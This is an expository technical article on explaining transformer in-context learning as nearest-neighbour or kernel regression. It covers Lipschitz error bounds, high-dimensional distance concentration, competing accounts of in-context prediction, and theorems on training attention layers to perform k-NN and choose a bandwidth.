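# Nearest-neighbour and continuity-based explanations of in-context prediction in transformers

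## What does it mean to predict from nearby examples, and when does that work?

In-context learning is prediction from examples in a model's prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Large language models do this routinely. They are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a list of numbers, update those lists layer by layer, and use the result to predict the next token. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that continues the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog". Each input-output pair in such a prompt is a demonstration, and the new input, here "chien", is the query.

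The same format works with numbers. Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on prompts that listed $k$ inputs, each followed by its output under a function $f$, and ended with a query input $x_{\text{query}}$. They used a fresh function for every prompt and measured how close the model's prediction came to $f(x_{\text{query}})$. Take $f(x) = 2x + 1$ and a prompt that shows its value at 0, 1 and 3:

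0 → 1, 1 → 3, 3 → 7, 1.2 → ?

A person who spots the rule will give the right answer, 3.4. Without the rule, they can still get fairly close by answering 3, the output at 1, because 1.2 is close to 1. Researchers disagree about which of these methods a transformer's behaviour resembles, and under what conditions.

The part of a transformer that carries information from the demonstrations to the query is softmax attention. It scores earlier tokens against the current one, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the tokens' content by those weights. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $v_i$ its content, then

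$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The exponential keeps every weight above zero, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The scores depend on matrices that the model learns in training, so training determines what counts as a match. Averaging by similarity seems well suited to predicting from nearby examples, a method statisticians had studied for decades before transformers existed.

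### Averaging over neighbours

Nearest-neighbour prediction (k-NN) averages the outputs of the $k$ examples closest to the query, or takes their majority label when the outputs are categories. Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026), in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces*, write it by sorting the examples by distance from the query $x$. With $y_{(i)}(x)$ for the output of the $i$-th closest example,

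$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}(x).$$

For the query 1.2, using one neighbour gives a prediction of 3. Using two adds the input 0 and gives 2, and using all three gives 3.67. Averaging helps most when the outputs are noisy. Györfi and colleagues consider an extreme case where every output is a coin toss between +1 and −1, unrelated to the input. The best prediction is then 0, and an average over $k$ neighbours differs from it with a mean squared error of exactly $1/k$. With noisy outputs, $k$ therefore has to grow as examples accumulate, but it must also be a vanishing share of them so that the neighbours stay close to the query.

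Kernel regression, which Nadaraya and Watson proposed separately in 1964, replaces the sharp cut-off after $k$ neighbours with weights that fall smoothly with distance:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The number $\sigma$, called the bandwidth, sets how fast the weights fall and so how wide the neighbourhood is. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* explains that a bandwidth near zero puts all the weight on the nearest example, while a very large one gives the plain average of all the example outputs. In the running example, the prediction at the query 1.2 is 2.89 with a bandwidth of 1 and 3.40 with a bandwidth of 2. The second value is correct, but only by luck, because the same bandwidth gives 2.68 at the input 0, where the output in the prompt is 1.

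The attention formula and the kernel formula are the same if a demonstration's attention score equals $-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ and its content is its output. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) starts from this equivalence and treats softmax attention as a nearest-neighbours regressor.

### Continuity, and how wrong a copied answer can be

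A neighbour's output is useful only if nearby inputs have similar outputs. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes a continuous function as one that "maps neighbors to neighbors". A function $f$ is continuous at $x$ if for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that all inputs within $\delta$ of $x$ have outputs within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. A theorem of Stone's, which Györfi and colleagues build on, implies that in finite-dimensional space the average squared error of k-NN approaches the lowest attainable level even when the function has jumps, provided that the outputs have a finite second moment and $k$ grows at the right pace. The 2024 work therefore goes too far when it concludes that a function must be continuous to be learnable. Predictions close to a jump stay bad, but the region where they are bad shrinks as the number of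 examples grows. If the function is continuous at a given query, the outputs of the nearest examples converge on the right one as those examples get closer to the query.

Neither result limits the error from a fixed number of examples, because $\delta$ is unknown. Consider the function

$$g(x) = 2x + 1 + c\,x(x-1)(x-3).$$

It is continuous, and it passes through the same three points as $2x+1$ whatever the value of $c$. At 1.2 it equals $3.4 - 0.432c$, so with $c = -1000$ the correct answer to the prompt becomes 435.4. Three demonstrations and the assumption of continuity therefore place no limit on the answer, and the same construction works against any finite number of demonstrations. Statistics has general theorems to this effect. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) recounts a "no free lunch" theorem for classification, under which some methods succeed in the limit on every problem,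 but no bound on their speed holds for all problems. For regression, *Analysis of the expected $L_2$ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) concludes that obtaining a rate of convergence requires first restricting the class of functions.

The simplest restriction caps the rate of change. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

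The guarantee for copying follows in one step. Let $x_{(1)}$ be the demonstration input nearest to the query, suppose its output is free of noise, and put it in the place of $x'$:

$$|f(x) - f(x_{(1)})| \le L\,\lVert x - x_{(1)}\rVert.$$

The left side is the error from copying the nearest output, so that error is at most $L$ times the distance to the nearest input. For $2x + 1$, $L$ is 2. The query 1.2 is 0.2 from the nearest input, so the error is at most 0.4, and the actual error is 3.4 − 3 = 0.4. For the query 10, the nearest input is 3, with output 7. The distance is also 7, so the error is at most 2 × 7 = 14, and the actual error is 21 − 7 = 14. The error equals the bound for every query because a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

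A similar bound holds for weighted averages. Because the weights sum to one, the error equals $\left|\sum_i w_i (f(x_i) - f(x))\right|$, which is at most $L \sum_i w_i \lVert x_i - x\rVert$, or $L$ times the weighted average distance to the demonstrations. The bound is looser when more weight falls on distant demonstrations.

Someone who knows $L$ can learn more from the prompt than the nearest output. *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026) uses the fact that every example confines $f(x)$ to the interval $y_i \pm L\lVert x - x_i\rVert$. The true value lies where all the intervals overlap, and the midpoint of the overlap is the guess with the smallest possible worst-case error. With $L = 2$, the three intervals at 1.2 meet only at 3.4, so that must be the true value. With the looser assumption $L = 3$, they overlap from 2.4 to 3.6, and the midpoint is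 3, the nearest output. At the query 10 with $L = 2$, the overlap runs from −7 to 21, and its midpoint is 7, again the nearest output. Copying that output therefore gives the smallest worst-case error there for someone who knows only the examples and how fast the function can change. It still misses by 14 because the true value is at an end of the overlap.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in $1D$* (2021) notes that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times $L/m$ when all we know is $L$ and the function's values at $m$ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) adds that neighbour averaging reaches the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions but not for smoother ones. Neighbour averaging therefore suits problems where little is known about the function beyond a bound on how fast it can change. If the function is known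 to be a straight line, averaging neighbours ignores that information.

### The range limit

Positive weights that sum to one impose a further limit. Replace every output $y_i$ in the average by the largest output shown, and the average can only rise; replace every one by the smallest, and it can only fall. Hence

$$\min_i y_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i y_i \;\le\; \max_i y_i.$$

At the query 10, no choice of $k$, bandwidth or distance lifts the prediction above 7. Similarly, a vote among the labels in the prompt can only return one of those labels. Such a vote can't account for the translation prompt, where the model produced "dog" although the only example outputs were "house" and "cat". An explanation by neighbours is far more plausible for a classification prompt, in which a few labels recur.

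The limit applies to any prediction made by averaging the shown outputs, but not to transformers in general. An attention layer averages learned representations of tokens, which need not be the outputs themselves, and later layers transform the result. A transformer can therefore predict a value outside the range of the shown outputs, and when it does, it cannot have produced that value by simply averaging them.

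### What "near" means, and what dimension does to it

Distances behave differently when inputs have many features instead of the single numbers used so far. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives the reason. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of $m$ contributions, one per feature. If these are independent with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the sum is close to $m\mu$. The distance is then about $\sqrt{m\mu}$, with a standard deviation near $s/(2\sqrt{\mu})$, which does not grow with $m$. For features drawn from a standard normal distribution, two random points are about 6.3 apart in 20 dimensions and about 141 apart in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases, so in high dimensions all points are far apart and at nearly the same distance from each other. *Breaking the Curse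 of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a nearest-neighbour problem as unstable if the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1 as the dimension grows.

Predicting from nearby examples can require a very large number of them, especially in high dimensions. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning*, the best achievable error over Lipschitz functions in $d$ dimensions shrinks like $N^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many examples, which is 8 times as many in one dimension and about 4.2 million times as many in 20. Garg and colleagues ran their main experiments in 20 dimensions, with about 40 demonstrations per prompt.

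Nearest-neighbour prediction often works better on real data than on independent random features. Points with thousands of coordinates may lie close to a surface with only a few dimensions, and *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proves that the convergence rate of k-NN depends on this lower dimension near the query. Lakshman and colleagues show that large searches remain stable if the variance of the distances does not vanish relative to their squared mean. A nearest-neighbour explanation is therefore more plausible for text, whose learned representations have considerable structure, than for random vectors in 20 dimensions.

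Predicting from nearby examples requires choosing a measure of distance, and different measures can select different neighbours. For the query (1, 0), the Euclidean (straight-line) distance is 1 to (1, 1) and 9 to (10, 0), so (1, 1) is nearer. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so (10, 0) is a perfect match. Changing the units of one feature from metres to millimetres can also reorder the neighbours. Words such as "chat" and "chien" have no distance between them until a model assigns them vectors.

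The freedom to choose any distance is a problem for explanations of in-context learning based on closeness. If we define the distance between two inputs as the gap between their correct outputs, every accurate prediction counts as a prediction from near neighbours. The explanation is informative only if the distance is defined without using the answers, for instance from the raw inputs or from a model's attention scores.

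### The prompt and the training data

"Observed inputs" can mean the demonstrations in the prompt or the model's training data. A query may be far from every demonstration yet typical of the training data, or it may be close to a demonstration in a prompt unlike anything in training.

Garg and colleagues tested whether closeness to the training data could explain their results. Each prompt used a linear function $f(x) = w^\top x$, where $w$ is a vector of 20 random numbers, and training used 32 million such vectors. If the model had picked the best of those vectors for each new prompt, its error would have been about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Its actual error with 40 demonstrations was below 0.001. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors reached a similar error, while the best of those vectors would have given about 0.5, so reusing the nearest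 training function cannot explain either model's accuracy.

Two of their other tests examine the two meanings separately. In the first, all the demonstration inputs shared a pattern of plus and minus signs that the query almost never had. This placed the query away from the demonstrations but kept every input at its usual size. The error with 40 demonstrations rose from 0.0006 to 0.004. In the second, they tripled all the inputs, which moved the whole prompt away from the training data but kept the relative positions of the query and demonstrations the same. The error rose to 0.58. Tripling the weight vector instead, which enlarges the outputs just as much, gave an error of only 0.028. For this model, moving the inputs away from the training data increased the error far more than moving the demonstrations away from the query.

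### Three accounts of in-context prediction

According to the neighbourhood account, a model's in-context prediction is, or behaves like, a weighted average of the outputs of nearby demonstrations. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes this account for language models, with similarity measured using the model's internal representations. This kind of prediction requires demonstrations close to the query, but it doesn't require a rule or previous experience with the task.

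On the function-fitting account, the model estimates a function from all the demonstrations and evaluates it at the query. One candidate procedure is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the formula as $\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the demonstration inputs, $y$ holds their outputs and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Another candidate is gradient descent inside the forward pass. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives an example of this behaviour in a small trained transformer whose attention had no softmax. With the demonstrations fixed and the query moved through 100 values, the model's outputs traced the least-squares line.

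Least squares also predicts with a weighted sum of the shown outputs, so it is closer to the neighbourhood account than it first appears. For the running example at the query 10, the weights on the outputs 1, 3 and 7 are −15/7, −2/7 and 24/7, which sum to one and give a prediction of 21. Unlike the weights in the neighbourhood account, two of these are negative and the largest exceeds one. Negative weights allow a prediction to fall outside the range of the example outputs.

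In the third account, task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to identify a task it knows from training, then answers from knowledge stored in its weights. The translation prompt fits this account well. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, suggest that models fall back on stored knowledge in a similar way when classifying text. When the demonstrations had little relevance to the query, language models outperformed classifiers trained on the same demonstrations.

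The accounts often agree on easy prompts. They diverge when an experimenter changes the prompt in particular ways:

| Change to the prompt | Neighbourhood account | Function-fitting account | Task recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query far outside the demonstrations | Prediction stays within the range of shown outputs | Prediction follows the fitted function out of the range | Prediction is right if the known task covers the query |
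| Extra features that do not affect the output | Accuracy falls, because the features distort distances | Accuracy holds once there are enough demonstrations to give those features a weight near zero | Little changes while the task stays recognisable |
| Swapped or random labels | Prediction follows the shown labels | Prediction follows the shown labels, if a function fits them | Prediction keeps to the labels' usual meaning |
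| All outputs multiplied by ten | Prediction grows tenfold | Prediction grows tenfold under least squares | Prediction grows tenfold only if the model knows the rescaled task |

The row on extra features is easy to check by hand. Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 3 gain a meaningless second feature, becoming (0, 5), (1, −4) and (3, 0), and the query is (1.2, 5). The nearest demonstration is now the first, and copying it yields 1 instead of 3. Least squares still returns 3.4. However, the example only shows a weakness of neighbour methods that use a fixed distance. Collins and colleagues prove that softmax attention can learn to ignore directions that never matter across its training tasks, and a neighbour method whose distance did the same would still return 3.

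Han and colleagues concede that their neighbourhood account of language models does not explain why accuracy often survives random labels. They also concede that it does not explain why the order of the demonstrations matters, since a weighted average is the same in any order.

Extrapolation distinguishes neighbour averaging from function fitting most clearly, because a weighted average with positive weights stays within the range of the example outputs, whatever distance measure or bandwidth is used. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) reports a test in which the prompt showed $f(x) = x$ at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the query was 0.5. Averaging the three closest outputs gives 0.3, and no average with positive weights can exceed 0.4. The trained model predicted 0.52.

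## Can attention be trained to average the labels of nearby examples?

A neighbour method weights demonstrations by distance, while an attention layer scores them by dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. One identity connects the two:

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert x'\rVert^2 - 2\,x^\top x'.$$

If both vectors have length 1, the right side is $2 - 2\,x^\top x'$, so a larger dot product always means a smaller distance. The layer scores demonstration $i$ against the query $x$ as $x_i^\top M x$, where $M$ is the query-key matrix, which the model learns in training. In the simplest case $M$ is a multiple $c$ of the identity matrix, and then

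$$x_i^\top M x = c\,x_i^\top x = c - \frac{c}{2}\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2.$$

The first $c$ on the right is the same for every demonstration. It multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same factor and cancels, which leaves

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-c\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{-c\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2/2}}.$$

These are the Nadaraya–Watson weights with bandwidth $1/\sqrt{c}$. A large query-key matrix therefore means a narrow neighbourhood, and a small one a wide neighbourhood. Suppose three demonstrations have dot products of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10 with the query, and labels of +1, −1 and −1:

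| Scale $c$ | Bandwidth | Weight of the nearest | Weight of the second | Weight of the third | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.0000003 | about 0 | 1.00 |

At scale 1 the prediction has the sign of the majority, and at scale 10 it already has the sign of the nearest label.

The derivation fails when the inputs differ in length, because the term $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ no longer cancels and long vectors get extra weight. In the earlier example with the query (1, 0), the dot product is 10 for (10, 0) but only 1 for (1, 1), which is much nearer. Most of the theorems below therefore place all inputs on a sphere of radius 1.

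### Training a layer to copy the nearest label

The algebra shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved that training can find them in one simple case. Each prompt has $N$ inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each with a label of +1 or −1, and a query from the same sphere. In the simplest version, the two labels are equally likely and independent of the inputs. The loss is half the mean squared difference between the layer's output and the label of the demonstration nearest to the query. The part of the layer that carries the labels stays fixed, so the output is always a weighted average of the labels, and training changes only the attention scores.

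Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, it cannot get stuck above the minimum, but this loss is not convex, so the usual guarantees don't apply. The output always lies between −1 and 1, so the loss never exceeds 2, whatever the weights. A convex function with such an upper bound everywhere must be constant, and this loss varies with the weights.

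The proof gets around the problem by using symmetry. The inputs have no preferred direction, so the gradient has none either, and if training starts from suitable weights, only two numbers ever change. One is the scale $c$. The other, $b$, lowers the query's score for itself from $c$ to $c - b$. This is needed because the query's dot product with itself is 1, the highest possible value, but its label is only a placeholder 0. Li and colleagues show that gradient descent drives both $c$ and $b - c$ to infinity and the loss to zero, provided that $b$ starts large enough and the prompt is long enough for the dimension. The bandwidth shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because $c$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

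The same growth explains the behaviour under distribution shift. Suppose every demonstration whose label differs from the nearest one's is farther from the query than the nearest one by at least $\delta$ in squared distance. Each such demonstration then has at most $e^{-c\delta/2}$ times the weight of the nearest one. If $c$ grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps, this bound falls as a power of that number. The theorem therefore covers almost any test prompt, including those with clustered inputs or labels that depend on the inputs, as long as the labels are bounded and the inputs stay on the sphere. The remaining error comes from queries close to a boundary between labels.

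The layer still converged in experiments with random starting weights, 16 to 64 demonstrations and 8 or 16 dimensions, but it converged more slowly for longer prompts and higher dimensions. On shifted test data with $\delta = 0.1$, the error fell much faster than the training loss, as the theorem predicts.

This result shows that attention can learn the nearest-neighbour rule when the training target is that rule's output. It gives no evidence that a model trained to predict well would learn the rule. With coin-toss labels, the rule is a bad predictor of a fresh label at the query, for which the best guess would be 0, as in Györfi and colleagues' example.

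### Voting among several neighbours

Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, prove that a single pass through one attention layer cannot always return the majority label of the $k$ nearest demonstrations. This holds for every odd $k$ from 3 up to two less than the length of the prompt, even when there are clear gaps between the distances.

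The case $k = 3$ contains the main idea. In one pass, the sign of the output is the sign of a weighted sum of the labels, where each label's weight depends on its own demonstration's distance from the query, not on its rank. Let A, B and C be demonstrations listed in order of distance from the query, in a prompt with at least two others.

1. Suppose A, B and C are the three nearest. When B and C agree and A differs, B and C must win. Their strengths must therefore sum to more than A's.
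2. Now move two other demonstrations, with opposite labels, closer to the query than A. A becomes the third nearest, while B and C drop out of the vote. A's label has to decide the result even if B and C both oppose it, so A's strength must exceed the sum of theirs.

The two requirements contradict each other. The two new demonstrations may not cancel exactly, but comparing each prompt with a copy in which the labels of A, B and C are flipped removes their contribution. The argument rules out an exact vote with equal weights, but not kernel regression, in which nearer demonstrations count for more, so it doesn't refute the neighbourhood account.

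The remedy is chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer. In Wu and Cao's construction the same layer runs $k$ times and adds one neighbour per run. Every token it writes holds a copy of the query's input, the sum of the labels picked so far and a record of which demonstrations they came from. To make that record possible, each demonstration has its own position code, a vector at right angles to all the others. The score has two parts:

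$$\text{score} = \alpha\,(\text{dot product of the inputs}) + \beta\,(\text{overlap of the position records}).$$

A demonstration that the model has not yet picked has no overlap with the record, so its score is $\alpha$ times its dot product with the query. One that it has already picked overlaps by 1, which adds $\beta$ to its score. A $\beta$ of about $-2\alpha$ is always enough to put picked demonstrations no higher than any of the others. Dot products between unit vectors run from −1 to 1, so unpicked demonstrations score at least $-\alpha$, and picked ones score $-\alpha$ or below.

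With the three demonstrations from the table and all scores divided by $\alpha$, the procedure runs as follows:

| Step | Score of the nearest | Score of the second | Score of the third | Sum of labels after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.05 | −1.20 | 0.10 | −1 |

The final sum is negative, so the answer is −1, the majority label. The same penalty keeps the model from attending to the query or to its own intermediate tokens, whose scores are −1, −3 and so on.

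Training only needs to show the model the first step, in which it retrieves the nearest demonstration's label and position. Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent, starting from a query-key matrix of zeros, then drives $\alpha$ to infinity, $\beta$ to minus infinity and $\beta/\alpha$ to −2. The query's dot product with itself exceeds its dot product with the nearest demonstration by between 0 and 2. The ratio tends to −2 because $2\alpha$ is the smallest penalty on the query that always gives the demonstration the higher attention score. This penalty, learned to exclude the query, later also stops the model from picking the same neighbour twice.

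In simulations with 20 demonstrations in 10 dimensions, accuracy approached 100% for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5. Models with the same architecture that answered in a single pass did much worse at $k$ = 3 and 5, even though a separate model was trained for each $k$.

### How wide a window does training choose?

In both of these results the training target fixes the number of neighbours. Collins and colleagues study a more natural problem, in which the layer has to predict the true function value and can choose its own bandwidth. A prompt shows $n$ inputs with noisy outputs $f(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, and training uses a new function for every prompt. The pretraining loss is

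$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\sum_i (f(x_i)+\epsilon_i)\,e^{x_i^\top M x}}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top M x}} - f(x)\right)^2,$$

where the average runs over functions, inputs and noise. The fraction is the layer's prediction, so minimising this loss amounts to finding the kernel that works best on average over the training tasks.

The best $M$ should depend on how much the functions vary between inputs. If every function is constant, the outputs differ only by noise and are equally informative, so the best $M$ is zero, which gives a plain average. If the functions jump between patches around individual inputs, every output except the nearest example's is misleading, so $M$ should be as large as possible. Li and colleagues' task is of this second kind.

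A rough calculation covers the cases in between. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the tasks and let $\sigma^2$ now stand for the variance of the noise. Suppose that the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional region and the predictor averages all outputs within a distance $h$ of the query. The function changes by at most $Lh$ over that distance, which adds at most $L^2h^2$ to the squared error. A share of about $h^d$ of the demonstrations falls inside the window, so the noise adds about $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. The sum

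$$L^2h^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{nh^d}$$

is smallest when $h^{d+2}$ is proportional to $\sigma^2/(nL^2)$. The best window is thus narrower for functions that change fast and for long prompts, which are likely to contain a very close demonstration. It is wider when there is more noise to average out.

Collins and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the pretraining loss behaves in this way for two kinds of task on the sphere. Affine tasks are straight-line functions with an intercept, and ReLU tasks have one slope on each side of a kink. In both cases the best $M$ is a single scale $c$ times the identity matrix, when the inputs favour no direction. With $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$, the scale for ReLU tasks satisfies, up to constants that depend on the dimension,

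$$\Lambda^{1/(d+2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \Lambda^{2/(d+2)}.$$

For affine tasks, the bounds have the same form with slightly different exponents. The bandwidth depends only weakly on $L$. In five dimensions, doubling $L$ multiplies $\Lambda$ by 4, which would shrink the bandwidth by about 9% if $c$ followed the lower bound and by about 18% if it followed the upper bound.

The simulations used five dimensions, started with 20 demonstrations, a noise level of 0.01 and $L = 1$, and varied one of these at a time. The size of $M$ grew more during training when $L$ was larger or the prompt was longer, and less when there was more noise. The pattern also held for cosine tasks, $f(x) = \cos(L\,w^\top x)$, which the theorem does not cover. When $L$ was varied, it also held for inputs that favoured some directions over others.

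These results describe the minimum of the loss, but don't establish whether gradient descent reaches it. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, analyse the training of a similar layer on $L$-Lipschitz tasks and find that its course also depends on $L$. When $L$ is below a threshold, the gradients are small and attention concentrates slowly but steadily. When $L is above the threshold, the gradients are larger and training has to take smaller steps, though a sufficiently large $L$ can still speed up learning by making the inputs easier to tell apart. In both regimes, the query ends up attending to demonstrations that share its input. However, the theorem assumes that all inputs come from a small set of vectors and that the prompt is long enough to contain each of them many times. The query therefore nearly always has an exact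 match, and copying that match's label causes no error. The theorem shows that attention learns to find a match, but provides little evidence about queries that fall between the demonstrations.

### When a trained window suits a new task

The window is fixed after training and should suit any new task whose outputs change at a similar rate, whatever the shape of the function. Collins and colleagues prove part of this by showing that a layer trained on ReLU tasks with Lipschitz constant $L$ has an error of at most about $L^2/\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ on every task with the same constant.

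To show necessity, they give lower bounds on the error when the new constant $L'$ differs from $L$. The window is too wide when $L'$ is larger, so the prediction mixes in outputs that are no longer relevant, and too narrow when $L'$ is smaller, which leaves noise that a wider average would have removed. They conclude that a similar Lipschitz constant is both sufficient and necessary for transfer.

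The proof of necessity is weaker than this summary suggests. The lower bound for $L' > L$ is about $L'^2/\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$, which exceeds the guarantee for matched tasks only if $L'/L$ is larger than $\Lambda^{1/(2d+4)}$. Ignoring constants, this threshold is about 2.8 for five dimensions, 200 demonstrations, noise of 0.01 and $L = 1$. The theorem therefore shows that a large mismatch is harmful, but does not establish whether a small one is.

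In the simulations, attention layers trained on affine, ReLU and cosine tasks with $L = 1$ did about equally well on each other's tasks. Changing $L$ tenfold mattered much more. Performance on cosine tasks with $L = 1$ dropped sharply when the layers had been trained on cosine tasks with $L = 0.1$ or $L = 10$. Layers trained on affine tasks with $L = 1$ did better on those cosine tasks than layers trained on cosines with either of the other values.

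The layer in these experiments can only average the shown outputs with positive weights, so it cannot fit a straight line even when every training task is one. The theorem identifies the best model among neighbourhood predictors, so it is not evidence that transformers in general learn only the rate of change.

### Linear attention and irrelevant directions

Much of the theory on in-context regression uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division and predicts $\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top M x$. Multiplying $M$ by ten multiplies each contribution by ten and leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so the layer has no bandwidth to adjust. Collins and colleagues prove that its error on ReLU tasks is at least a constant times $L^2$ for every choice of $M$, and always predicting zero also achieves an error of that order.

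They attribute the gap to the missing window, but it also has a simpler cause, the intercept in ReLU tasks. The output of linear attention is proportional to the query, so reversing the query's sign reverses the prediction, whereas the intercept stays the same. A single linear attention layer can't reproduce the intercept, whatever weights it gives to near and far demonstrations. The lower bound therefore doesn't extend to deeper models that combine linear attention with other layers.

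Softmax attention can also adapt the shape of its neighbourhood. Another theorem covers tasks that are all linear functions of the same few directions of the input, while the remaining directions carry random values of any size. The best $M$ is then proportional to $BB^\top$, where the columns of $B$ span the relevant directions. This matrix removes the irrelevant directions from the input before the layer compares it with the demonstrations. The proof requires either noiseless outputs or prompts of two demonstrations, and it considers only symmetric matrices below a certain size. In simulations with ten dimensions, two of them relevant, and 50 slightly noisy demonstrations, softmax attention learned the relevant directions for affine, quadratic and cosine tasks, but linear attention did not. The error of softmax attention fell as it learned them.

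Learning the distance in this way only partly solves the problem that extra features pose for neighbour methods, because $M$ is the same for every prompt. If a feature matters in some tasks but not others, $M$ has to include it, and it will distort distances in the prompts where it is irrelevant. Least squares avoids this because it estimates each feature's coefficient from each prompt's demonstrations.

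### Curved surfaces with few dimensions

The rates above get worse quickly as the dimension grows, but real inputs often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, extend the analysis of attention to this case. They consider inputs on a smooth curved surface with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$ coordinates, and functions that satisfy

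$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\mathrm{dist}(x, x')^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

where the distance runs along the surface. This is the Hölder condition. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the Lipschitz condition, and smaller values allow more abrupt changes over short distances.

The first construction is a transformer with five layers that computes kernel regression exactly. The first four layers subtract each demonstration's input from the query and compute the squared distances. The last layer applies softmax to these distances and averages the demonstrations' outputs with the resulting weights. Because the network computes the distances explicitly, the inputs no longer need to have length 1. But the network can be large, with up to $nD$ attention heads (score-and-average units that work in parallel) per layer, or 800 for 40 demonstrations with 20 coordinates each.

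Given enough training tasks, the squared error of the best-fitting network of this kind shrinks as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface, not the number of coordinates. For a Lipschitz function on a two-dimensional surface, halving the squared error takes 4 times as many demonstrations. If the inputs filled all 20 dimensions, it would take about 2,000 times as many.

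Making the bound small may take a very large number of training tasks. Its second term grows with the length of the prompt and shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. For the two-dimensional surface in 20 coordinates, with 40 demonstrations, making that term small would take trillions of tasks. That many tasks would be sufficient but may not be necessary, and the experiments worked with far fewer.

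In one of these experiments, Shen and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on an ordinary sphere and compared the last layer's attention weights with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 for prompts with 4 demonstrations, 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. They take this as confirmation that the model implicitly performs kernel regression. The support is moderate at best, because four points often correlate strongly by chance, and at 32, where chance matters less, the kernel accounts for somewhat under half of the variation in the weights. However, the comparison may understate the match, because the kernel's bandwidth was the same for all prompt lengths, whereas the theory calls for a narrower one in longer prompts.

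### Why local polynomials beat local averages

For functions with a well-behaved slope, averaging is wasteful. Near the query, such a function is approximately

$$f(x_i) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,(x_i - x),$$

so a weighted average of the outputs misses $f(x)$ by about $f'(x)\sum_i w_i(x_i - x)$. The error vanishes only if the demonstrations balance around the query. In the running example of $2x + 1$, with inputs 0, 1 and 3, query 1.2 and bandwidth 1, the weighted mean of the inputs is 0.945. That is 0.255 too low, and the slope of 2 turns it into an error of 0.51, which is why the kernel prediction was 2.89 instead of 3.4. At the edge of the data all the neighbours are on one side, and no bandwidth removes the imbalance.

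Local polynomial regression corrects for this error. Like kernel regression, it gives nearby demonstrations more weight, but it then fits a line or a higher-degree polynomial to them by weighted least squares and predicts the polynomial's value at the query. A local average is the special case in which the polynomial is a constant. With Gaussian weights, a local line gives exactly 3.4 at the query 1.2 and 21 at the query 10, for every bandwidth, because all three demonstrations lie on one line. For a curved function, a local line removes the error due to slope but leaves a smaller error due to curvature, which a higher-degree polynomial removes.

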